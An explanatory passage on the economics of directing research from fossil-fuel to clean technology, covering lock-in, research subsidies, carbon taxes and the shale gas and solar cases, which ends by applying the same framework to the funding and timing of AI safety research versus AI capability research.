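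But Sousa's estimate comes from year-to-year changes. A driver can't put electricity in a petrol car when petrol gets expensive, but can buy an electric car when the old one wears out. The climate argument is about substitution over decades, including with technology not yet developed. The model also predicts that if the inputs are complements, research goes to the lagging clean side without any policy. Car makers instead took out nearly three times as many dirty patents as clean ones, and Jo finds that technical change at French manufacturers mostly favoured dirty energy, despite a recent shift. An elasticity above 1 therefore fits the history of research better, while Sousa's figure is better read as evidence of how much a sudden carbon price would hurt. Poor substitution would be a more serious problem for the case if it persisted as electric cars spread, and Sousa finds no sign of improvement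 over the last two decades.

Electricity looks more favourable. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous cite two studies with elasticities above 3. One of them, Stöckl and Zerrahn's *Substituting Clean for Dirty Energy* (2023), used a detailed simulation of power generation to study larger shares of clean power than exist today. But wind and solar power depend on the weather, so a grid needs other sources for windless nights. Lazkano and Pham (2019) examined electricity patents worldwide from 1963 to 2011 and found that a 10% higher coal price reduced renewable innovation by 3.6%. They attribute this to coal plants supplying power when renewables can't, which makes coal partly a complement to wind. A higher natural gas price had no statistically significant effect.

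Better batteries and other storage would make wind a closer substitute for coal, so the elasticity depends partly on research. In a model by Gentile (2023), research on storage raises the elasticity enough to allow a complete transition to clean energy. But Gentile finds that the clean energy subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022, are too weak to bring about that research. Jo and Miftakhova (2024), in *How constant is constant elasticity of substitution?*, let the elasticity vary with the share of clean energy and found strong feedback between the two. If they are right, poor substitution today is partly a reason to start research on storage early, though not a good reason to subsidise only solar panels.

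### Energy-saving research

Some research lets people use less energy of any kind, rather than replacing fossil fuel. Energy and the other inputs to production are complements. A bakery with a cold oven, for example, can't make more bread by hiring more bakers. Research incentives therefore work in the opposite way from the case of clean and dirty energy, which are substitutes.

Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), whose work Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe, built a model of the American economy to explain why energy's share of total costs has been fairly stable over the long run. Energy use hardly responds to prices in the short run, which implies an elasticity of substitution close to zero between energy and the combination of labour and capital. Energy's cost share should therefore rise and stay high when energy gets more expensive. They argue that it falls back because a larger energy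 bill makes energy-saving research more profitable. Such research took off after the oil shocks of the 1970s and brought the share back down.

Dechezleprêtre and Hémous work through a simple version with a constant supply of energy. If a success is equally valuable in proportion in both fields, research shifts back and forth until the two pay equally well. Energy's share of spending then settles at:

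η_P / (η_P + η_E)

If the chance of success in energy-saving research, η_E, is nine times the chance in other research, η_P, energy ends up with 10% of spending, whatever its share was at the start. A field that falls behind gets more research, so there is no lock-in.

Hassler and colleagues argue that markets do not systematically choose the wrong research in this setting. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous conclude that a carbon price can provide most of the incentive needed for energy-saving technology, and that research subsidies are far less important than for clean energy. This limits the fourth premise, that markets undervalue what later researchers gain. Markets may still undervalue that gain here, but this does not keep research in the wrong field for long.

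A market that corrects itself can still do so slowly. Casey (2019), also described by Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, compared a model in which energy savings have to come from research with the usual climate model, in which firms can switch away from energy immediately. Under the same carbon tax, emissions fell more slowly in the model with research, and total emissions were significantly higher. This slower response is a reason to introduce a carbon tax early even without lock-in.

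### Research that makes dirty technology less dirty

A more efficient petrol engine burns less fuel per kilometre. It also makes petrol cars cheaper to run, so people may drive more and have less reason to buy an electric car. Such grey innovation can therefore raise or lower total emissions.

Dechezleprêtre and Hémous divided dirty research into work that saves fuel and work that improves dirty technology in other ways, such as making engines faster. The two are complements, so without policy, scientists in the dirty sector work on both and emissions grow. A government can make emissions fall by moving enough scientists to fuel-saving work, but it has to keep them there forever, because any other kind of improvement to dirty technology increases the demand for fuel.

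Relying on fuel-saving research to cut emissions can slow growth substantially. Suppose that both kinds of dirty research are equally easy and support growth of 2% a year without policy, that the elasticity between the fuel-using part of dirty technology and the rest is 0.5, and that labour earns two thirds of revenue. Fuel-saving technology then has to improve more than four times as fast as the rest for emissions to fall. This permanently occupies about four fifths of the scientists and reduces growth to about 0.8% a year. If clean research could also support growth of 2%, and clean and dirty inputs were close enough substitutes, a temporary clean subsidy would reduce emissions without this permanent loss. Engine efficiency also has a physical limit, which strengthens the case for clean research.

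Cleaner fossil fuels can cause a similar problem. The American shale gas boom reduced emissions at first because power companies burned gas instead of coal. But Acemoglu, Aghion, Barrage and Hémous (2021) found that the boom also made fossil fuel research more profitable, and that the ratio of green to fossil patents in electricity fell substantially from 2011. In their model, the boom eventually raises emissions and justifies larger subsidies for clean research.

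The 2012 paper by Acemoglu and colleagues contains a variant with no clean sector at all. All production uses the same kind of machine, and research either makes the machines more productive or makes them pollute less. If all machines are alike and the workforce is set at 1, output and the environment follow these equations:

Y = A^(1−α) × x^α

S(t+1) = (1 + δ) × S(t) − ξ × e^(1−α) × x^α

As before, A is productivity, x is the number of machines and S is the quality of the environment. The new term, e, measures how dirty a machine is. Without policy, output grows without limit and the environment ends in disaster.

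When productivity rises, firms buy more machines in the same proportion, so pollution is proportional to e^(1−α) × A^α. If α is one third and productivity grows by 2%, e has to fall by 1% to keep pollution constant. Suppose that reducing e by 2% takes as much research as raising A by 2%, and that growth is 2% a year when all scientists work on productivity. To keep pollution constant, one third of the scientists must then work on reducing it, and growth falls to about 1.3% a year.

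Subsidies for research that reduces pollution from dirty technology have to be permanent, because pollution starts growing again as soon as productivity improves without further reductions in e, the pollution per unit of dirty output. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that this research complements dirty technology, since it reduces the harm from existing machines instead of replacing them. A chimney filter, for example, is useful only while the chimney is in use. The subsidies also reduce long-run growth, but the best policy still combines them with a carbon tax, provided that patents expire or that research has spillovers.

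Early research still helps in this variant, because later researchers can start from cleaner machines. But clean technology never overtakes dirty technology, so starting early doesn't allow support to end sooner. This matters for AI safety research too, to the extent that it makes AI systems less harmful without replacing them.

### When clean researchers can use dirty knowledge

The 2012 model assumes that better fossil fuel technology does not help clean researchers. But offshore wind engineers learned from oil platforms, and hybrid cars contain petrol engines. If researchers in a lagging field can borrow from the leading one, they should make progress more easily, which makes research in the lagging field more attractive.

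Whether borrowing from dirty technology removes lock-in depends on how much easier it makes clean research. If dirty machines are twice as productive as clean ones, clean research has to succeed about 1.6 times as often as dirty research to be equally profitable when ε is 2, and about 2.5 times as often when ε is 3. If borrowing helps less than that, the larger market for dirty machines keeps dirty research more profitable. Acemoglu and colleagues note that their main results still hold with some borrowing, as long as clean technology can keep improving without further advances in dirty technology.

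*Transition to Clean Technology* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016) uses data from American energy firms between 1975 and 2004 to model clean and dirty technologies that can build on each other's advances. Firms can make each product with either technology, and they use whichever is cheaper after tax. Each technology improves in steps of about 6%. Most successful research moves a technology one step beyond its own best version, but 4% of successes are breakthroughs that move it one step beyond whichever technology leads. A clean firm 20 steps behind can therefore take the lead with one breakthrough instead of 21 ordinary successes. The 4% is roughly the share of new firms in the data that made a major entry into the field.

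At the start, dirty technology is ahead in most products, usually by only a few steps. In 11% of products it leads by 20 steps or more, which makes it at least 3.4 times as productive. In the paper's simulation without policy, clean research quickly falls to almost nothing, clean technology eventually disappears, and the temperature rises by another 11°C over 200 years. This contradicts Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, who describe the model as one where research eventually turns clean by itself.

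The best policy is a large research subsidy in the first few decades and a carbon tax that starts very low, reaches almost 90% after about 130 years and then returns to zero. It keeps the temperature increase below 2°C. The welfare losses from other policies, expressed as a share of consumption, are:

| Policy | Loss compared with the best policy |
|---|---|
| Best carbon tax, no research subsidy | 1.9% |
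| Best policy after a 50-year delay | 1.7% |
| 43% clean research subsidy and 23% carbon tax | 1.2% |
| Constant 63% research subsidy and 13% carbon tax | 1.0% |

The 43% is an estimate of the research subsidy that American clean energy firms already received through federal funding. Without a carbon tax, a subsidy of this size is too small to redirect research, and the welfare loss is close to 100%. But when it is added to a moderate carbon tax, the combination does better than the best possible carbon tax without a subsidy.

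The loss from waiting fifty years is modest because people consume more during the delay and because the model assumes fairly low climate damage. If the damage is five times as large, the loss rises to about 12.5%. With the lower damage, a government that waits should also act less forcefully afterwards, because the technology gap is by then too wide for a quick switch to be worthwhile. The switch then takes about 300 years.

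In this model, the government subsidises clean research because moving researchers into it is a cheaper way to reduce future emissions than a very high tax today. Without climate damage, the best policy would include no research subsidy. The case for the subsidy therefore does not depend on researchers being underpaid for what others learn from them, and someone who doubts the fourth premise could still support the subsidy.

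Direct evidence also supports the fourth premise. Dechezleprêtre, Martin and Mohnen (2017) used citations among 1.3 million patents to measure knowledge spillovers, or how much later inventors learn from earlier ones. Spillovers were 40% larger for low-carbon technologies than for high-carbon ones. The difference comes mostly from the newness of clean technology, and other young fields such as information technology have spillovers of similar size. This supports subsidising clean research over fossil fuel research, but not over research in every other field.

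Breakthroughs do little to prevent lock-in in the 2016 model, but the model also assumes they are rare. Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues got similar results with breakthrough rates of 3% and 5%. Those results don't show what would happen if, say, a third of clean advances could draw on the leading technology.

Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe two other models that allow knowledge to pass between fields more generally. Fried (2018) used the oil shocks of the 1970s to estimate how research responds to energy prices. In that model, the carbon tax needed to cut emissions by 30% in twenty years is 19.2% lower when research can change direction than when it can't, a useful but modest reduction. Hart (2019) also included energy-saving research and physical limits. The best policy still combined a carbon tax with a clean research subsidy, but shared knowledge made the subsidy less important relative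 to the tax.

### A shift that happens without policy

Coal overtook wood in Britain without a climate policy or a shortage of wood. Lemoine (2024), in *Innovation-Led Transitions in Energy Supply*, argues that a model of the next energy transition should be able to produce such a shift. Without a policy, the 2012 model produces a transition away from fossil fuel only if that fuel becomes scarce, and Lemoine traces this to an assumption about machines and fuel.

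A coal plant needs both coal and turbines. In the 2012 model, the elasticity of substitution between machines and the other inputs in a sector is exactly 1. Lemoine puts the elasticity between machines and fuel at about 0.4, which makes them complements. Once turbines are very good, the amount of coal limits how much power a plant produces, and another improvement to the turbine earns little. Scientists start moving to less developed technologies, even though coal still supplies most of the energy. As they improve those technologies, energy supply eventually shifts to them.

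Fitted to data on coal, gas and renewables, Lemoine's model predicts that, without any policy, energy supply will gradually move from coal to gas and then to renewables. This contradicts the claim that a dominant technology keeps its lead until policy intervenes. But the market makes this move more slowly than it should. The best carbon tax in the model still redirects most research to renewables immediately, and it moves energy supply to renewables without a long period of gas. So the case for redirecting research early doesn't depend on permanent lock-in, although without lock-in, delay would add decades of emissions rather than make the switch ever harder.

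The choice between a tax and a subsidy is much less settled. Lemoine finds that the best carbon tax alone is worth twice as much as the best research subsidy alone, but in the 2020 draft of the same paper, the tax provided only 40 to 60% of the subsidy's benefit. The draft also lists several earlier models in which taxes did better and others in which subsidies did. Because the ranking reversed between two versions of one paper, it is a weak basis for policy. In both versions, research should move at once. In the draft, a fifty-year delay made the tax up to 50% more valuable than the subsidy, which suggests that research support in particular loses value with time.

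### Scarce researchers and slow-moving equipment

The 2012 and 2016 models fix the number of scientists, so a subsidy for all research would only raise their pay. A subsidy for clean research draws scientists away from other fields, which economists call crowding out. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous cite Popp's 2004 work on the growth lost to crowding out.

How much this matters depends on what the scientists would otherwise have done. A combustion engineer who moves to batteries gives up engine improvements that the world will soon have little use for, but if a medical researcher moves, the loss may be greater than the gain. The evidence on crowding out is mixed. Higher fuel prices reduced patents on dirty car technology and increased patents on clean car technology, but firms in Europe's carbon market increased their low-carbon patents without cutting other research.

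Universities can also train more scientists, but that takes years, so a government that expects to need many battery researchers in 2040 should start training them well before then. The scarcity of researchers is therefore a reason to avoid a sudden large programme, and partly a reason to start a smaller one sooner.

The 2012 model also has no long-lasting equipment. Firms buy new machines every period and workers change sectors freely, so a country can abandon coal without closing any plants early. Pottier, Hourcade and Espagne (2014), in *Modelling the redirection of technical change*, call this an "incorporeal economy" and consider the model too aggregated to guide policy. They argue that its values for the elasticity, carbon sinks and the productivity of researchers conflict with scientific knowledge. They find that, with more realistic values, the results are even more pessimistic and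 research subsidies do not make ambitious climate policy cheap during the transition.

In *Climate Policy and the Energy Transition*, Sarkis (2026) models an economy with long-lasting equipment, where firms can stop burning fossil fuel quickly but can build renewable capacity only gradually. If a government imposes a strict carbon price at once, energy runs short before the new capacity is ready. In the model, phasing in an emissions limit instead of imposing it immediately improves welfare by 2.26 percentage points, or by 5.06 points if the limit covers firms but not households. Subsidies for renewable energy reduce the welfare loss from moving fast but don't eliminate it.

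Technology in this model doesn't respond to policy, so the model isn't evidence against early research. It supports doing research early and cutting emissions more gradually, as Goulder and Mathai's work suggested. Slow construction is also a poor reason to delay, because a country that can add capacity only gradually has to start sooner to meet a given deadline.

The table gives the main conditions and how each affects the case:

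| Condition | Effect on the case for acting early |
|---|---|
| Clean and dirty energy are close substitutes | Strengthens it: dirty research keeps its lead without policy, and temporary support can reverse this |
| They are weak substitutes | Weakens it: research still needs redirecting, but only a permanent carbon tax can control emissions |
| Research saves energy in general | Removes lock-in: a carbon price does most of the work, though an early one still helps |
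| Research only reduces pollution from existing machines | Early work helps, but support has to be permanent and slows growth |
| Clean research can use dirty knowledge | Weakens it: a little borrowing changes almost nothing, while a lot could end lock-in |
| Markets shift to clean energy slowly by themselves | Research should still move early, but a delay does not lock in fossil fuel |
| Researchers are scarce | Raises the cost of a sudden switch and favours early training |
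| Equipment lasts for decades | Favours phasing in emission cuts, with little effect on the case for early research |

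## Whether the effect of temporary support lasts

In the 2012 model, a government can stop subsidising clean research once clean technology leads, because researchers then choose clean research for the profit. Governments have raised and cut support for clean energy several times since the 1970s, and fossil fuel prices have also risen and fallen. These episodes are a rough test of the prediction, though several things changed at once in each.

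### Energy research after the oil shocks

Governments responded to the oil shocks of the 1970s largely by funding research. Dugoua and Moscona (2025), in *The Economics of Climate Innovation*, show that public spending on energy research rose steeply around 1980, with much of the increase going to nuclear power, and then declined through the 1990s. Patenting also rose and then fell. Popp, Pless and colleagues (2022), in *Innovation and Entrepreneurship in the Energy Sector*, found that clean energy's share of the world's patents fell in the mid-1980s as energy prices dropped.

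The research of the 1970s did not sustain itself, which is what the model predicts when support ends too early. Solar panels cost $80 a watt in 1978, and solar power was far from overtaking coal when the funding ended.

Some of the work survived anyway. Japanese firms kept solar cells in production by building them into consumer electronics, and Japan later subsidised panels for homes. When Germany created a mass market after 2000, the technology was ready for it. According to Issues in Science and Technology, silicon cells still had over 90% of the solar market more than 60 years after their invention. In a patent stock that depreciates by 20% a year, research from 1980 has almost no weight by 2000, so this measure can badly understate the lasting effect of research when a technology stays in use.

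It is hard to say how much of this the 1970s programmes caused, because electronics firms had their own reasons to improve solar cells and the solar industry could adapt equipment from chip factories.

The next wave of clean research was much larger. Wind power, energy efficiency and energy storage each had a share of all patents three to five times higher in the late 2000s than during the first energy crisis. Popp and colleagues note that by then governments also guaranteed prices for clean power or required utilities to buy it, whereas in the 1970s they had mainly funded research.

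### What cheap gas did to clean research

American shale gas production grew more than twelvefold between 2007 and 2018, thanks to horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing, which cracks the rock to release the gas. Power companies burned the gas instead of coal, which emits more than twice as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity. *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the boom cut emissions per unit of electricity by 11.5%. Total emissions from electricity fell by only 4.5%, because cheaper power led people to use more of it.

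The boom also made clean power less competitive. In the study's figures for 2006 to 2010, a megawatt-hour cost $73 from clean sources and $78 from gas. The study represents the boom by halving the cost of the fuel, which brings gas power down to about $47. Clean power, at an unchanged $73, then costs about 55% more than gas power.

Clean research fell at the same time. Renewable energy's share of American patents dropped from 1.9% in 2009 to 0.8% in 2016. American inventors filed 2,955 patents on clean power in 2009 and 860 in 2016. The ratio of renewable to fossil patents also began to fall in Canada, France and Germany.

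To check whether gas prices were responsible, Acemoglu and colleagues compared countries from 1978 to 2016. When gas prices were 10% lower, the ratio of clean to fossil patents was about 2.5% lower two years later. This is only a correlation, but if it is causal, halving the price of gas would lower the ratio by about 16%. The American ratio fell by about 30% between 2006–2010 and 2011–2015, so a halving of the gas price would explain roughly half of the fall. Gas prices may explain more, because a comparison between countries leaves out any response to worldwide price changes.

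In the study's model, emissions from American electricity are higher from about 2023 than they would have been without the boom, and by 2100 they are 30 to 35% higher. As in the 2012 model, all research eventually goes to either clean or fossil technology, and it goes to clean technology only if that technology starts above a certain level of productivity. Cheap gas raises that level. If American policy had stayed as it was from 2006 to 2020, the boom would have moved the country from the clean path to the fossil one, which the study calls a fossil-fuel trap.

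A government can avoid the trap by supporting clean research more generously. The best research subsidy in the model is around 70% without the boom and 25 percentage points higher in the boom's early decades. With that subsidy and a carbon tax, cheap gas makes the country better off.

The model's ratio of clean to fossil patents falls from 1.52 to 1.08, close to the actual fall from 1.47 to 1.02, even though nobody fitted the model to those numbers. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because, in the model, gas causes the whole fall. If anything else reduced clean research in those years, the model overstates the effect of the gas boom.

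### Other explanations for the fall in clean patents

There were probably other causes, because clean patenting fell around the world. Estimates of the fall differ a lot. Popp and colleagues counted inventions filed in at least two countries and found that by 2015 clean patents had fallen to about half their 2010–2011 peak. Dugoua and Moscona used a similar rule with several more years of data and found a drop of only 2% at the American patent office and 11% at the Japanese one, with a low point in 2014 and new highs by 2020. A Brookings Institution count of American patents, reported in MIT Technology Review's *Clean Technology Innovation Is in Decline* (2017), doubled between 2001 and 2014 and then fell by 9%.

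Weaker climate policy is probably the best single explanation. Spain cut its solar subsidies in 2008, even for panels already installed. Germany announced cuts in late 2010, just as patenting peaked, and Italy followed. The prospect of a national climate law in the United States faded after the 2010 election. Patenting peaked at other times in fields that depended less on these policies, such as hybrid and electric cars (2007) and energy-efficient buildings (2012).

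Funding also fell. Venture capital funds, which invest in young companies, lost more than half of what they put into clean technology between 2006 and 2011, and by 2013 their yearly investment in the sector had fallen by over 80%. Cheap Chinese solar panels also reduced the research budgets of American and European competitors, but this cannot be the main cause, since American wind patents declined just as much.

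Popp and colleagues also considered whether researchers had used up the best ideas. This has some support, because solar and wind patents began to draw on a narrower range of other fields at about the time patenting fell. But patents on electricity grids also fell, without any such narrowing. The peak, rather than the fall, may have been unusual. Solar patents in 2015 were still 53% above their 2006 level, compared with 16% for patents of all kinds.

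This suggests that clean research could not yet sustain itself in 2011. Low-carbon patenting later recovered, which is evidence against a lasting worldwide setback, especially since fossil fuel patents did not recover. The European Patent Office's *EPO-IEA study highlights need to accelerate innovation in clean energy technologies* reports that low-carbon patents grew by 3.3% a year from 2017 to 2019, while fossil fuel patents had been declining since 2015. But patenting in renewables such as wind and solar had been falling for nearly a decade, according to Energy Daily's coverage of the same study. The recovery therefore does not refute the shale gas study, which counted patents on power generation and left out batteries and grids.

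### Solar panels and batteries

Solar power is the technology most likely to have crossed the threshold. In 2000, Germany introduced feed-in tariffs, which guarantee the owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity over many years. By 2015, Germany had spent over $66 billion supporting solar power. Chinese manufacturers expanded to supply the German market and others like it, and in 2010 and 2011 the China Development Bank offered these manufacturers $47 billion in credit.

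Then European demand collapsed. China introduced its own national feed-in tariff in 2011, and its factories sold their panels at home instead. By 2022 Chinese firms had more than 80% of the world market at every stage of panel production. Germany's generous support was temporary, but solar power continued to receive support worldwide because China took over as Europe cut back.

The price of solar panels fell from $80 a watt in 1978 to less than $0.50 in 2015, and to around $0.10 on the world market by 2025. The price of lithium-ion battery packs also fell, from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to BloombergNEF's yearly survey.

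Research accounts for a large part of these falls. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate by Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik that public and private research caused about 60% of the fall in solar panel costs between 1980 and 2012. They also cite a study that attributes about half of the fall in Chinese wind turbine prices between 1998 and 2012 to new inventions. Ziegler, Song and Trancik attributed more than half of the decline in lithium-ion battery costs up to the early 2010s to research, and most of the rest to larger-scale production and cheaper materials. Factory improvements have mattered more in solar power since silicon technology matured.

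These percentages do not show how a government should divide its budget between research and purchases. Much of the research was private, and firms did it because feed-in tariffs had given them customers. Without the tariffs, some of that 60% would not have happened.

The World Economic Forum (2025) argues that early solar subsidies looked expensive but were worthwhile because they started a cycle of lower costs and higher sales, and that a carbon price would have been less likely to start it. The second claim is plausible for a technology that is far behind, since a moderate carbon tax mainly moves power companies from coal to gas.

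However, the subsidies paid the same for any kind of panel, so nearly all the money went to silicon, which was ready to install. Start-ups working on other materials could not compete with cheap Chinese panels, and none of the American start-ups gained a significant share of the market. Silicon may therefore be locked in, as water-cooled nuclear reactors were.

### The American reversal of 2025

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave the United States its most generous clean energy subsidies so far, and a law passed in July 2025 withdrew many of them. Buyers of electric cars lost their tax credit at the end of September 2025. Wind and solar farms qualify for theirs only if construction began by early July 2026 or they are running by the end of 2027. Credits for nuclear power and battery storage last longer.

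Electric cars' share of new car sales in the United States fell from about 10% in the last quarter with the credit to about 6% in the next, partly because people had hurried to buy before the deadline. In December 2025, Ford announced charges of about $19.5 billion as it cut back its plans for electric cars. It also decided to use a battery factory in Kentucky for grid storage, which still qualified for support. Worldwide, sales of electric cars grew by about 20% in 2025.

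The effect on innovation is not yet visible. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, so most of those filed since the law passed will not appear before January 2027.

In the shale gas study's model, the United States escapes the fossil-fuel trap if the 2022 subsidies are permanent, and the welfare loss from the gas boom shrinks from 1.5% of yearly consumption to about 0.4%. Withdrawing the subsidies moves the country back towards the policies that lead into the trap. These results are not forecasts, and the model leaves out the rise of Chinese manufacturing. This omission matters because American power companies can buy cheap foreign solar panels even if American researchers stop working on them.

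Foreign markets also affect research. Popp and colleagues describe a study in which a given policy had 12 times as much effect on inventors at home as on inventors abroad. Yet foreign policies together had twice the effect of domestic ones, because foreign markets are much larger. If this still holds, the American withdrawal will hurt American inventors most, while demand in China and Europe will keep much of the world's clean research going. But one working paper links the European solar cuts to a fall in research by South Korean manufacturers, who exported 70% of their production.

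### Why expectations matter

A research project started today may not earn anything for years, so its value depends on policy at that time. Suppose a team can work on either an engine part or a battery. The engine part would earn $12 million. The battery would earn $20 million if subsidies continue and $5 million if the next government ends them. The battery is the better choice only if the team thinks the subsidies have at least a 47% chance of surviving. If the team thinks the chance is lower, it will stay with engines even while the subsidies are in force.

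A promised carbon tax can also redirect research today, as Greaker and Heggedal argued, but only if inventors believe the promise. Spain's retroactive cut gave investors a reason to doubt such promises elsewhere. There is some evidence that people respond more to a carbon tax than to an equal rise in the market price of fuel, perhaps because they expect the tax to last.

Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. *Carbon Lock-In: The Role of Expectations* (Van der Meijden and Smulders, 2017) models an economy in which fossil fuel is scarce and research can make its use more efficient. The same economy can either switch to renewables or stay with fossil fuel, depending on what firms expect. If they expect a switch, they see little point in improving fossil technology, so fossil energy stays inefficient and the switch happens. If they expect fossil fuel to remain in use, they make it more efficient,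 which removes the reason to switch.

Smulders and Zhou (2026), in *Self-fulfilling prophecies in the transition to clean technology*, go further and question whether lock-in explains the slow start of clean research at all. Investors who could see that clean technology would eventually win should invest in it early, but they may hold back if they expect other investors to hold back. Scientists in the 2012 model can do the same when clean and dirty technology are nearly equal. When clean and dirty inputs are good substitutes, investing early and holding back can both be stable outcomes.

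Committing to a future carbon tax does not solve this problem in their model. The tax can correct for the harm from emissions, but each investor still has to guess what the others will do. Smulders and Zhou conclude that the best policy also needs a coordination device, something that leads investors to expect each other to move. A firm end date for sales of petrol cars might work if people believed it.

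They suggest that such a coordination failure may explain why green patenting slowed. The timing fits, since investors lost confidence in climate policy in several countries at about the same time. But subsidies and funding also fell in those years, and patent counts cannot separate the effect of the cuts from that of gloomier expectations.

### Whether there is a threshold

Solar panels and batteries fit the idea of a threshold. Research on them faltered when support fell in the 1980s and again after 2011, when they were still expensive. Panels kept getting cheaper as they became competitive, even though Germany and Spain had cut their subsidies. But China was still supporting them, and the American reversal involves only one country, so nobody has yet seen what happens when all the large governments withdraw support from a clean technology that has taken the lead.

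If there is a threshold, it differs between technologies and moves over time. About 35% of the emission cuts needed to reach net zero by 2070 depend on technologies that were still prototypes or demonstrations when the European Patent Office and the International Energy Agency published their study. Cheap solar panels are not a reason to stop supporting those technologies. The threshold for solar power itself would rise as more panels are installed, because they all produce electricity during the same sunny hours, so each additional panel is worth less to the grid unless storage also improves.

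A fall in fossil fuel prices also moves the threshold further away, as the shale gas boom did. Clean research needs the most help at such times, but governments feel the least urgency about energy. Public research budgets shrank after oil prices fell in the 1980s, although the model implies they should have grown.

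## Safety and capability research in AI as two directions of research

The proposal to put safety ahead of dangerous technology is older than the climate models of clean and dirty research. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a ban on a profitable technology would probably never hold everywhere. Imperfect enforcement may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal if the banned technology is a weapon that copies itself. Governments might still influence the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom called this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In biology, it would mean promoting vaccines and delaying biological weapons.

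Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies to promote rather than delay, because he thought that the world would have to face its dangers eventually and that it could help with other dangers. Later writers applied his idea about the order in which to develop technologies to safety and capability research within AI.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) uses low-emission technology as its model case and distinguishes substitute, safety and defensive technologies. For a coal plant, a wind farm is a substitute, a chimney filter is a safety technology, and an air purifier in a nearby house is a defensive one. The climate argument is about substitutes, while most AI safety research is more like the filter. The paper adds that its approach works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives, and finds that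 both are sometimes possible.

### Models that divide research between output and safety

In *Life and Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2016) models research as producing either ideas that raise consumption or ideas that save lives. Suppose that when people's incomes double, an extra dollar becomes worth a quarter as much to them. They will then give up at least four times as many dollars, and so at least twice the share of their income, for the same cut in their risk of death. In Jones's model, a society with such preferences should shift research towards saving lives as it gets richer, even though its consumption will grow more slowly than it could.

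Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) applies similar reasoning to disasters that could end civilisation. In his model, consumption raises the risk, a stock of safety technology lowers it, and scientists can work on either consumption or safety technology. For moderate parameter values, the risk first rises, because a poorer society spends little on safety, and then falls as the society gets richer. Faster growth increases the risk at first but improves the chance of long-run survival.

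Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell later took this further, showing that faster technological development can lower the total risk if staying at the current level of technology is itself risky, as Gan explains in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Suppose civilisation faces a 1% risk every year until safety technology is good enough to eliminate that risk. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is 63%, but if it takes 50 years, it is about 40%. The example assumes that moving faster doesn't raise the yearly risk. If the danger instead comes from each step to a stronger technology, speed alone doesn't change the total risk.

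This result is a weaker objection to steering research than it seems. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as a single thing that advances faster or slower, so they do not consider what happens if only safety advances faster. These growth models also mostly describe the choices of a planner who counts the whole risk. The planner, rather than profit, determines what scientists work on, so the models have nothing like the lock-in of the 2012 climate model. They provide evidence of how much safety research a society should want, but little evidence of how much companies will do.

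Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from what people already pay for safety. American agencies value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. The right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending lowers the risk, which is very uncertain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that society invests far too little in AI safety research, but its results are extremely sensitive to how much people dislike risk. Its framework takes growth rates as given, so it can't determine how fast AI should progress.

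Gan's own model is closer to the climate models because a single AI company has to choose between the two directions. It divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and paying customers. The danger per month is:

λ = (h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ) × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the company's best model, Ḟ is how fast F is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h is the danger of having a model of capability F in use for a month, and k is the danger of training a stronger one, per unit of capability gained. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers in the same proportion. In the baseline, safety research gets 5% of the computing power and S grows by 0.086 a month, so eight months of this research halve the danger at every later level of capability.

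In Gan's baseline, AI advances in 18 months from automating coding to beating the best human experts in every field, and there is a 75% chance that people lose control of it. These numbers come mostly from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that they are not estimates. Moving some computing power from customers to safety research, with more moved early on, lowers the chance of losing control from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

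In the work of Jones and Aschenbrenner, safety research grows as society gets richer, whereas Gan finds that it should come early. This is partly because early knowledge protects at every later level of capability, and the danger in the model is assumed to end after 18 months. Learning also depends on the share of computing power that safety research gets, not on the amount. The company's computing power grows eightfold over the period, so a 5% share in the first month uses one eighth as many chips as the same share in the last month and produces just as much knowledge.

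The second assumption makes early safety research appear to require very few resources. Two further baseline assumptions are that safety knowledge never goes out of date and that it works equally well on stronger models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper, more realistically treats the productivity of safety research as unknown.

### Who pays for safety research

The first premise of the climate argument, that research follows profit, fits capability research well, since better models bring in customers. It also fits some safety research. A company whose coding assistant deletes customers' files will lose business, so it has a financial reason to fix the problem. But most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe are not the company's customers, and no company could pay compensation for harm on that scale. Governments and charities support some of the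 safety work that customers would not pay for, and some researchers pursue it out of their own concern.

The fourth premise, that markets undervalue what later researchers gain, also partly applies to AI research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety research has high upfront costs and large spillovers, and that markets therefore probably supply too little exploratory safety research. If one company finds a reliable way to tell when a model is lying, its competitors can use the method without having paid for the failed attempts.

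Capability research also has spillovers. The climate literature could justify favouring clean over dirty research because low-carbon patents had 40% larger spillovers than high-carbon ones. Making the same argument for AI requires showing that competitors and later researchers gain more from safety results than from capability results.

A different justification from climate economics applies more easily to AI safety. In the 2016 model by Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues, the government subsidises clean research because that is a cheaper way to prevent future harm than a very high carbon tax today. AI companies pay no comparable tax on the catastrophic risk they create, so the case for supporting safety research directly is, if anything, stronger. Insurance premiums could partly substitute for such a tax, because an insurer would charge less for safer products. But *When Does Regulation by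 Insurance Work?* warns that insurers can't be expected to fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on the products they insure.

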